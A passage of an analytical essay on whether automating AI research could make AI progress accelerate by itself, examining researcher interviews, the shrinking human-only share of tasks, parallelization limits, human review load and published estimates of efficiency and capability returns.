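The proponent answers that there is no reason for gains from faster thinking to run out at the present speed of human thought. Researchers who had always been 50 times slower than us could make the same case against becoming as fast as we are, and they would be wrong. In the 100-day project, though, those slow researchers would spend 98% of their time thinking, so they would have much more to gain than we do. How much we would gain depends on how much of our own time goes on experiments, which the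 thought experiment doesn't show.

Critics also point out that today's companies have organised their research around their current ratio of staff to computing. A slow company placed in today's industry would struggle, partly because the largest training runs take longer than a week. A company that had always worked with so little labour would have automated more of its routine work and done better, which makes the loss from slow thinking look smaller. The proponent replies that researchers have already worked at very different ratios, since computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, but they had years to adapt to each ratio.

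### What five researchers expected

In March 2024 Forethought interviewed five researchers who run these experiments. It asked them to imagine an AI company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, which had the same skills but thought 30 times faster. That would give the company 900 times as much thinking. The copies would run on extra computers, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

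| Researcher | Estimated progress with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

No human tasks remain in this scenario, so $h$ is zero, but nobody expected anything close to a 900-fold speedup. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Their answers vary because they disagree about how much research time is spent waiting. If the whole gain came from thinking 30 times faster, the inverted form of Amdahl's formula would imply that experiments and other fixed delays take 48% of the original time at a speedup of 2, and about 2% at a speedup of 20.

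They disagreed just as much about how much better experiment design would help. Two of them expected it to speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15%, while two others expected that part to go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One said that near-perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another thought that a few experiments account for most of the value, so choosing more of those could help a lot.

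Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a tiny and probably biased sample. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who already expect fast progress. The copies were also only as skilled as the staff they replaced, so the interviews don't test what superhuman taste could do. The interviews can't confirm AI 2027's multiplier of 25 either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland used them to calculate it. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the average answer of about 5, doubled it because the question covered all AI progress rather than software alone, and multiplied by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher.

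### Limits on parallel work

A company could use its extra thinking to do more things at once, but only as far as it can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times.

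AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each run only so far. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell's model therefore limits effective research input by whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology". The latter is the tools and methods for dividing and combining work, such as a system that coordinates a team of AI agents.

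Most growth models leave this limit out. They assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell finds three possible outcomes once AI has fully automated research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
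- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell expects automated research to eventually bring a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they write. His argument is strongest against forecasts that rely on huge numbers of AI researchers. AI 2027 relies on them less than it might seem to, because Kokotajlo and Lifland treat a 30-fold increase in researchers as only a threefold gain.

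This limit largely doesn't apply to better choices. Trammell treats improving taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research, because an AI that chooses better experiments doesn't need to run more of them at once. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore depend mostly on how far taste can rise above the human level. The main evidence on that is a survey of eight people about differences between human colleagues.

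The limits on parallel work are easier to measure. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

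## Whether the human share shrinks as AI improves

The human-only share of AI research, $h$, probably won't stay fixed, because each new generation of models can do some tasks that only people could do before. If AI learns to do nine-tenths of the human-only work, the ceiling on speedup, $1/h$, rises tenfold. Forecasting the ceiling a few years from now therefore mostly means forecasting how $h$ will change.

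### Three paths

A hypothetical project took 100 working days before AI, including 50 on tasks that only people can do. AI's time horizon, $H$, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, then keeps doubling.

If each doubling lets AI take over the same fraction of the remaining human-only work, $h$ declines steadily towards zero and the ceiling on speedup keeps rising. If AI never takes over some tasks, perhaps because a company reserves them for people, $h$ declines to a floor. If research keeps creating new tasks that AI can't do at first, $h$ settles at the level where new human work appears as fast as AI learns to do the old work.

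The table shows the days of human-only work left in the project, with the ceiling on speedup in brackets. At each doubling, AI takes over 59.7% (Tadepalli's estimate) of the human-only work it can learn. With the floor, 5 of the 50 days always remain human-only. With renewal, each doubling adds 5 days of new human work.

| Doublings of $H$ | Steady decline | Floor | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (2) | 50 (2) | 50 (2) |
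| 1 | 20 (5.0) | 23 (4.3) | 25 (4.0) |
| 2 | 8.1 (12) | 12 (8.1) | 15 (6.6) |
| 3 | 3.3 (30) | 8.0 (13) | 11 (9.0) |
| 6 | 0.2 (465) | 5.2 (19) | 8.6 (12) |
| no limit | 0 (none) | 5 (20) | 8.4 (12) |

After one doubling, the three ceilings are too close for any existing measurement to tell apart, but after six doublings, one is more than twenty times the others. A few years of rapidly falling $h$ would therefore be poor evidence that $h$ will keep falling.

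A floor and renewal also respond differently to better AI. A floor falls only if the rules change or AI becomes able to do something it couldn't do at all before. Under renewal, $h$ settles at the new human work per doubling divided by the fraction that AI takes over, which here is 5/0.597, or 8.4 days. If AI learns faster, that fraction rises and $h$ falls. But if each doubling created 30 days of new human work, $h$ would stay at 50% indefinitely.

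There is some reason to expect each of these. Companies reserve decisions for people, and many scientists say that AI has left them with more untested hypotheses than before, and testing these is new work. In the talk that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan predicts radically different jobs and a lot of adaptation, which is closest to renewal. But even if people have plenty of new work, $h$ could fall if AI learns the new tasks quickly enough.

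The need for humans to check AI's output acts much like a floor on the human share. With a review load of 5%, three doublings of steady decline in that share raise the speedup ceiling to only 12x, instead of 30x without review.

### From time horizons to the human-only share

Tadepalli couldn't use Anthropic's automation index to estimate how fast $h$ shrinks, because the company published only totals. He estimates it from task lengths instead, in four steps.

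1. Rank research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for each.
2. Assume that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Weight each task by its hours. The human-only share is then the share of all working hours that goes into tasks longer than $H$.
4. Assume that, above some length $H_0$, this share follows a power law, which means that it falls by the same proportion every time the length doubles.

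With $h_0$ for the human-only share when the horizon is $H_0$, this gives:

$$h = h_0 \left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)^{-k}$$

The exponent $k$ determines how quickly long tasks become rare. Doubling $H$ multiplies $h$ by $2^{-k}$. Tadepalli's main estimate of $k$ is 1.31, so each doubling leaves 40.3% of the human-only work. If the human-only share starts at 50%, three doublings reduce it to $0.5 \times 0.403^3$, or about 3%.

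His data come from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. METR paid skilled people to do them, and 96 have human completion times he could use. Half of these took less than about 25 minutes, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Only 15 took more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the total hours. Tadepalli sets $H_0$ at four hours and fits the power law to those 15 tasks.

METR found that AI time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, three doublings take 13 months, and 92% of the remaining human-only work shifts to AI each year.

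That seems too fast, perhaps because the fitted curve puts too little of the work in long tasks. On the curve, $h$ is 50% when $H$ is about 5.4 hours. Three doublings later, $H$ is 43 hours, roughly a working week. So if AI research looked like METR's tasks, only 3% of the work would be in tasks that take a person longer than a week. Many research projects take months. They could still fit the curve if they consist of separate tasks that each take a few days, but then the estimate depends on how people divide projects into tasks, and someone has to put the pieces together.

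### How reliable the exponent is

If task lengths followed a power law, the estimate of $k$ would be about the same wherever the fit started. For METR's tasks, the estimate more than doubles when the fit starts at four hours instead of one. Tadepalli also fitted the curve to the work that experienced open-source developers did on their own projects.

| Tasks included in the fit | Number | $k$ | Human-only work automated per doubling | Ceiling after three doublings from $h$ = 50% |
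|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 5.9 |
| METR's tasks over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 9.1 |
| METR's tasks over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 30 |
| Open-source tasks over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 98 |

A likely cause is that the longest tasks are missing. Some of METR's tasks had an eight-hour limit, and only five of the 31 tasks that METR thinks would take eight hours or more have measured times. In Tadepalli's sample, the share of hours in tasks longer than a given length falls from 74% at four hours to 37% at eight, and then must reach zero by 18.5 hours because the sample ends there. A single power law fitted to both ranges is steeper than one fitted only to the first. The problem is worse in the open-source data because METR asked the developers to choose tasks of at most two hours.

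Tadepalli compares his estimate with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest of which takes 605 hours. GDPval gives a similar exponent, 1.34, but he notes that the two aren't directly comparable because the GDPval exponent is based on the number of tasks instead of hours. For a true power law, the exponent for hours is lower by exactly one, or 0.34, because a task that is twice as long contains twice the hours. Each doubling of $H$ would then automate only 21% of the remaining work, and three doublings would raise the ceiling from 2 to about 4. Most of the GDPval jobs have little to do with AI research, but GDPval is the only one of these datasets with tasks that take weeks.

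This suggests that 60% per doubling is more likely to be too high than too low. Even at slower rates, AI would take over much of the remaining human-only work each year. If $H$ keeps doubling every 131 days, that share is 63% with an exponent of 0.52 and about half with an exponent of 0.34. Whether either rate would be enough for AI progress to keep accelerating is a separate calculation.

### What task length leaves out

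No AI completes every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Tadepalli justifies the sharp threshold with a model by Toby Ord, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed at 71% of 8-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

The required success rate matters less for Tadepalli's estimate than for how much of the work people can stop doing today. He needs only the growth rate of the horizon, which METR found to be the same at 50% and 80% success. In Ord's model, AI reaches 99% reliability on tasks of a given length six doublings of the horizon after it reaches 50%, which takes over two years at the recent pace.

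METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. A computer can score them, their scope is clear, and they require little outside context. METR rated each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than 8. So even if the tasks had the right distribution of lengths, they could still be a poor guide to how long a task AI can handle in a real laboratory.

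A harder problem is that length may be the wrong way to rank tasks. Choosing what to study next might take a senior researcher an afternoon, so by Tadepalli's ranking, AI should learn to do this before it can carry out a three-day coding job. If it is actually much harder for AI, such choices set a minimum amount of human work that a longer time horizon won't reduce.

There are exceptions in the other direction too. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Few tasks have taken more human working time. Yet in the same newsletter Zvi calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, and people write good essays in a day. Others rate AI's writing more highly, but ranking tasks by how long they take people can't explain why AI could help prove the Riemann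 Hypothesis while anyone still doubted its essays.

Finally, Tadepalli's equation assumes that $h$ declines steadily. His list of research tasks is fixed, which rules out renewal, and a power law never levels off, which rules out a floor. His data can help estimate how fast $h$ falls if it falls steadily, but they can't show whether it will.

### Human effort that grows with novelty

Liang's model, in which human effort grows in proportion to the size of a project, contains an argument that the human share will persist. He treats a piece of work as a long series of small decisions. A decision is novel if the AI can't predict what the person wants from what it already knows, so the person has to specify it. If a fraction $n$ of decisions are novel, and checking, correcting and dividing up the work cost $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ per decision, then the human effort for $E$ decisions is:

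$$\text{human effort} = (n + c_1 + c_2 + c_3)\,E$$

Human effort stops growing with the work only if all four terms are zero. There is no intermediate case, such as effort growing with the square root of the project's size. Liang calls this his model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

He simulated how much a better agent helps when 30% of the decisions are novel. An agent that got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. A much better agent got 99% and 70% right and caught most of its own errors, which cut the effort to 0.36. Specifying the novel decisions accounted for 0.30 of that, so even an agent that made no mistakes would have needed nearly as much human effort.

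However, Liang held the novel fraction at 30% for both agents. Novelty in his model depends on what the AI can predict, and an AI that has learnt more about a field, or about the person it works for, should be able to predict more. In another simulation, he varied how much the AI could infer about what the person wanted, and human effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when it could infer nothing to 0.06 when it could infer 99%. So the model allows the human share to shrink steadily from one generation of AI to the next. It implies only that making the project larger won't reduce the human share for any given AI.

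Liang also argues that people have to check an agent's work at intervals because its errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. He adds that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of engineering, and concludes that checks become rarer only slowly as agents improve. But his assumptions imply that the same amount of engineering makes checks about ten times rarer each time. To keep the chance of an error between checks below 20%, a person has to check every 22 steps at 99% reliability and every 223 steps at 99.9%.

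If agents learn on the job, human effort could stop growing in proportion to the size of a project. Suppose an agent learns from every answer, so that its chance of needing to ask is inversely proportional to the number of decisions it has already seen. It would ask about 7 or 8 questions over the first 1,000 decisions and about one more over the next 1,000. An agent that always asked about 10% of decisions would ask 100 questions over each 1,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for his framework to fail. He points out that agents now keep notes on their current task but don't retrain themselves while working on it.

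Liang's case is more convincing for exploratory research. Researchers often don't know what they want until they see a result, so the AI has nothing to predict and someone has to react to the result. This could keep creating work for humans however much AI learns, unless an AI decides for itself what is worth pursuing. Liang leaves that possibility out of his model, but OpenAI hopes to build such an AI with its automated researcher.

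### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats research as a search for improvements that get used up, like apples picked from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents pick much faster but can reach only the lower apples, and each new generation of AI can reach a little higher.

Suppose agents can reach a fraction $\theta$ of the improvements. If people have done an amount of searching $P$ and agents an amount $A$, the fraction still on the tree is:

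$$\text{improvements left} = \theta\, e^{-(P+A)} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-P}$$

The first term covers tasks that both people and agents can do, and the second covers tasks that only people can do. Agents can't reduce the second term, however long they work.

For example, suppose people working alone find half of the remaining improvements each year. A new generation of agents can then find 60% of what is left, and quickly finds nearly all of that share. People alone would have taken 1.3 years to get down to the remaining 40%. After that, people again find half of the remainder each year, so the agents have moved research forward by 1.3 years but haven't made it any faster. In most other models of AI research, the same agents would produce a lasting increase in speed.

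The human share also rises again after it falls. When the new agents arrive, only people can find 40% of the remaining improvements. If agents search ten times as fast as people for the same money, the company does best to spend on agents until they have found about 93% of the improvements within their reach, then go back to spending on people. Only people can then find 90% of what is left. The share stays high until a new generation of agents can find more of those improvements. This resembles renewal, except that the human work already existed, and its share grew because AI did most of the rest.

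In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty of METR estimated that an AI agent could improve a well-studied algorithm about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same paper they put it at around a month. They stress that running the agent a second time doesn't add another week's worth of progress, because the first run has already made the easy improvements.

Time horizons are also hard to convert into $h$ because METR measures them on fresh tasks, while an AI company asks agents to improve systems that earlier agents have already worked on. The same agent would have a shorter time horizon on those systems, and more of a company's research will involve them as it uses agents more widely.

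The evidence for the model comes largely from optimisation contests. In one, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The best human contributions involved new ideas. Muon, a new method for updating a model during training, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, one of them by replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library. Researchers who built benchmarks for this kind of work describe a similar pattern, in which agents make code faster but rarely invent a new algorithm.

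Some of AI's gains have been large, though. The AI system TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of one piece of code used in protein prediction by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the problem said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. This is still a low apple in the model's sense, since people already knew the idea, and it suggests that low apples can be very valuable. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer low apples in pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, where testing whether a change will work at full scale is expensive.

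They also expect progress to look smoother in practice than in their model, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery can bring new improvements within the agents' reach. AI also helps people find improvements faster, which the model leaves out. If enough improvements lie just beyond the agents' current abilities, each generation of agents could find enough of them to produce a larger gain in ability than the last, and the process would sustain itself without people. In the model, the human share could therefore fall to almost nothing, depending on how many easy improvements are left, which nobody knows.

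### Whether AI is learning to judge

All these arguments depend on how quickly AI gets better at judgement. If it does so at roughly the rate it gets better at coding, $h$ will decline more or less steadily. If judgement lags far behind, $h$ will level off for years at the share of research that requires judgement.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Its best model increasingly chose better next steps than the company's researchers did, and its agents outperformed people on a safety project that had a score to aim for. Both results show agents getting further on problems that someone else had chosen.

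The rising success rates of OpenAI's agents are harder to interpret, because many of the successes needed human help. The rates could be rising because the agents need less help or because researchers have got better at helping them. Only the first would lower $h$. Counting only the successes without human intervention, separately for each task length, would distinguish the two.

*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding because computers can check the results there, and that skill in those fields may not carry over to others. The essay casts doubt on the idea that smarter people owe their ability to a few general tricks, which an AI could learn in one field and use everywhere. If there are no such tricks, AI would have to learn research judgement from examples of research judgement, which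 are scarce and slow to produce. The essay also lists other explanations for METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled, including a one-time jump of the kind that Cunningham and Shetty's model produces.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis weakens the case for a low limit on AI's reach, at least in mathematics. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" on a long list. The Riemann Hypothesis was clearly not an easy problem. However, the proof may be weak evidence about judgement, because mathematicians had chosen the problem and stated it precisely long before, and a computer could check the answer. According to Zvi, the proof was originally 17.4 million lines long in the formal language Lean, too long for any person to review. Anthropic has since used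 Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

Companies can't necessarily make up for weak judgement by running more agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. He finds that more agents solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. If the pattern holds, running more copies of a model speeds up the tasks that AI already does, but only a better model lowers $h$.

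## When progress keeps accelerating with people still in the process

A falling human-only share, $h$, raises the ceiling on research speedup, but it doesn't guarantee that AI progress keeps accelerating. Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more and more research input to keep its pace. Progress accelerates only while AI adds research input faster than this requirement grows, and the tasks left to people limit how fast AI can add it.

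### A one-time rise in pace

Suppose a company has a fixed staff and fixed computing power, and each doubling of its AI technology takes twice as much research as the one before. Its staff alone would need 20 months for the next doubling. Then AI learns to do 90% of the work and becomes so abundant that research input reaches its ceiling. If nothing can replace human work on the other 10% ($\sigma = 0$), that ceiling is 10 times the old level.

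The next doubling takes 2 months instead of 20. But $h$ stays at 10%, so research input can't rise further, and the following doublings take 4, 8, 16 and 32 months. By the fifth doubling, technology is growing more slowly than before AI arrived. AI still helps a great deal, since the staff alone would have needed 320 months for that doubling, but progress is no longer accelerating. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the ceiling would be 100 times the old level, which adds only three more doublings before the company falls below its old growth rate.

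Tadepalli defines self-sustaining acceleration over the long run, so a temporary rise like this one doesn't count. In his equations, this acceleration makes technology infinite within a finite time, which can't happen in reality. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people or AI have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. So in practice, progress could keep accelerating only until it reached limits like these.

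### Two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, the growth rate of technology is the pace of progress divided by the current level, $A$:

$$\text{growth rate} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

As before, $R$ is research input, $\lambda$ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ is positive when ideas get harder to find. The growth rate keeps rising only if $R^{\lambda}$ grows faster than $A^{\beta}$.

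Research input can't exceed the total labour of people and AI, or the human ceiling, which is $(1/h)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what people produce alone. Progress can keep accelerating only if both limits rise fast enough.

**Efficiency.** With computing power fixed, AI labour grows only if AI does more research work per unit of computing. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises this efficiency by $\eta$%. AI labour then grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$, and it outruns the growing difficulty of ideas if:

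$$\lambda\eta > \beta$$

**The human-only share.** Suppose the same 1% improvement shrinks $h$ by $\mu$%. The human ceiling then grows in proportion to $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$, and it rises fast enough if:

$$\lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

Rapid gains in efficiency can't make up for a slow fall in $h$, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company has more and more AI labour but too little human work to go with it, as in the 20-month example. If only $h$ falls fast enough, AI can do nearly every task but there isn't enough AI labour to do them. For example, a company with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour can't get more than 101 times the research input of its staff, even if $h$ falls to almost nothing.

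### How fast the human-only share has to fall

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure $\eta$ or $\mu$ directly. Tadepalli instead measures progress against cumulative research, which is the total research input so far. When research grows steadily, the two conditions require both efficiency and the human ceiling to more than double each time cumulative research doubles.

Because the ceiling depends on $h$ through the exponent $1/(1-\sigma)$, it doubles when $h$ shrinks by a factor of $2^{1-\sigma}$.

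| $\sigma$ | Fall in $h$ needed for each doubling of cumulative research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.61 | 24% |
| 0.83 | 11% |

At these break-even values, growth settles at a constant rate, so $h$ has to fall faster for progress to accelerate. When AI work can partly replace human work, a smaller fall is enough.

Tadepalli estimates that $h$ actually falls 2.5-fold, or about 61%, for each doubling of research input, which he measures by staff at leading AI companies. He combines his conversion of time horizons into $h$ with the growth rates of staff and time horizons. Staff has doubled about every ten months since late 2022. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days, but partly because companies trained their models with more computing power. Software improvements account for about 46% of that growth, so with fixed computing power, horizons would double about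 every nine and a half months. Each doubling of staff therefore goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon from software alone, which by his estimate lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

A 61% fall in $h$ is enough even at $\sigma = 0$, where Amdahl's ceiling applies. But that estimate depends on Tadepalli's steep curve of task lengths, which probably puts too little research work in long tasks. If he had fitted the curve to METR's tasks longer than one hour, instead of those longer than four, $h$ would fall by about 31%. That is enough if $\sigma$ is 0.61 but not if it is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. With an exponent of 0.34, which GDPval implies for working hours, $h$ would fall by about 22%, slightly too little even if $\sigma$ is 0.61. So $h$ is probably falling fast enough, but by a smaller margin than Tadepalli's main estimate suggests.

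### Why no single value of $h$ ends the acceleration

The conditions for continued acceleration depend on how fast $h$ falls, not on its level. Suppose one company has an $h$ of 40% that falls 2.5-fold with each doubling of cumulative research, and another has an $h$ that stays at 2%. At $\sigma = 0$, the first company's ceiling starts at only 2.5 but rises to 6.3, 16, 39 and then 98 over four doublings, while the second company's ceiling stays at 50. People still do some of the work in both companies, but progress can keep accelerating only in the first.

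For the same reason, acceleration doesn't require AI to take over research completely. In Tadepalli's model, $h$ never reaches zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with different equations. He compares how much each gain in AI's ability adds to later research with how much harder it makes the next gain. Gains compound when the first effect is larger, which can happen at any level of ability. Fast progress alone doesn't show that gains are compounding, because a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips.

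$h$ still limits research input at any given moment. If a company permanently reserves 0.1% of the work for people, $h$ eventually stops falling and the acceleration has to end, but it could continue until research input was close to 1,000 times what people produce alone. If the company reserved 10%, the acceleration would end near 10 times.

### Checking has to shrink too

Tadepalli's conditions leave out the review load, $v$. If $v$ stays fixed, the acceleration ends even if $h$ falls to zero, because research input can't exceed $1/v$ times its old level.

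With checking added, his model therefore also requires $v$ to more than halve with each doubling of cumulative research. A higher $\sigma$ makes the required fall in $h$ easier to achieve, but not the fall in $v$, because checking sets the same limit at any $\sigma$. Computer-scored tests might bring $v$ down this fast for making code run faster, but nobody has shown a comparable decline for choosing research directions.

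Burtsev's model has a related term for the share of AI's potential contribution that gets through evaluation and into the next system. He notes that this share can be high even with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate the results efficiently, and can be low in a highly autonomous process whose results keep failing evaluation. As AI produces more, human review can become a bottleneck and lower the share again.

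People can also slow the acceleration without stopping it, by lengthening the time between one AI system and the next. Suppose each generation can return at most 1.5 times the gain that went into it, however many AI researchers the company has. If human safety tests and release decisions stretch a generation from six months to nine, the same growth takes 50% longer. Training takes time too. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from the start.

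### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, the number of times the limit doubles when cumulative research doubles. The efficiency returns are $\lambda\eta/\beta$, and the capability returns, which describe the human ceiling, are $\lambda\mu/((1-\sigma)\beta)$. Both have to be above one.

His main estimate for capability is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required.

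He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Main estimate | Median draw | Middle 95% of draws | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above one in 49% of draws. Slow efficiency growth was the only obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration in 37% of draws, and the share of tasks that only humans can do was the only obstacle in 7%.

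The median for capability is well below 3.45 because the main estimate uses favourable values for $\sigma$ and the task-length exponent. It sets $\sigma$ to 0.61 and the exponent to 1.31, while the middles of their ranges are about 0.42 and 0.99. The median is the better guide because there are good reasons to think both main values are too high.

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

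Tadepalli's figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, he infers that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. Two estimates based on the computing needed to train language and image models give 2.5- to 2.7-fold a year. The fourth counts only improvements that help small training runs as much as large ones, and gives 9% a year.

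If he had left that last estimate out and divided its weight between the other two training estimates, the efficiency returns would be about 1.24. If he had used it alone, they would be 0.1. Companies found most of the large gains while they were using more and more computing power, and some of the methods behind those gains work well only in large training runs. Such gains might stop if computing power stopped growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies may have found methods for large runs because they needed them. With fixed computing power, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

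### Why 49% is not a forecast

The 49% is a share of input combinations, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and nobody knows how likely each value within them is. Wider or narrower ranges would give a different percentage. He also had to combine figures from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the estimate from model prices covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

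His model also leaves out several important things. It treats computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, so AI never has to wait for experiments. If he counted computing for experiments as research input, that input would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency returns would be 0.8 because the same progress would have taken more research. Even this adjustment doesn't show what would happen if a shortage of experiments held up everything else.

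The model also leaves out research judgement better than any human's, which has the opposite effect. In the model, an AI that chooses research directions better than the best person is only more efficient at one task. AI 2027 forecasts much larger gains from better choices. The 49% therefore omits both a major obstacle to acceleration and a major source of it, and there is no way to tell which matters more.

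Tadepalli concludes from the low efficiency returns that limiting efficiency growth would be the easier way to prevent self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency returns would have to fall by only about 6%, while capability returns would have to fall by about 70%. This comparison depends on his main estimates, though, and the 6% figure is not very informative when the efficiency returns could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52.

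### A feedback loop that is still too weak

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, estimates the current strength of the feedback loop in which more research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% increase in research leads, after one pass through this loop, to a further increase of more than 1%.

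The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research input roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research input again, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

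The actual gain is probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research input 1.5-fold instead of doubling it, so each round of the loop brings a smaller gain than the last. To meet the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

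The 9% is more likely to be too high than too low. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It covers people's work, but research also needs computing power for experiments.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. If the first eight points made research 1.2 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, each of the later points added about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Nobody has published figures for each model that would show whether this happened. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop isn't sustaining itself yet, but don't rule out that it soon will be.

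### How scarce human work weakens the loop

Human-only tasks weaken the step from more capable AI to more research. In the 100-day project, doubling the task speedup from 10 to 20 made the research 17% faster, but doubling it from 100 to 200 would add only 2%. If $h$ stays fixed, each further improvement in AI adds less to research, and the loop weakens even if the other steps work just as well. The loop stays strong only if better AI also takes over tasks that only people could do before.

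The paper also offers a way to estimate this step from a company's budget. If a company spends its research budget well, 1% more of any input raises total research input by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. A point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. So if AI labour takes 20% of the research budget, one point adds about 3 to 6% to total research input. For one point to add 15%, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on AI labour.

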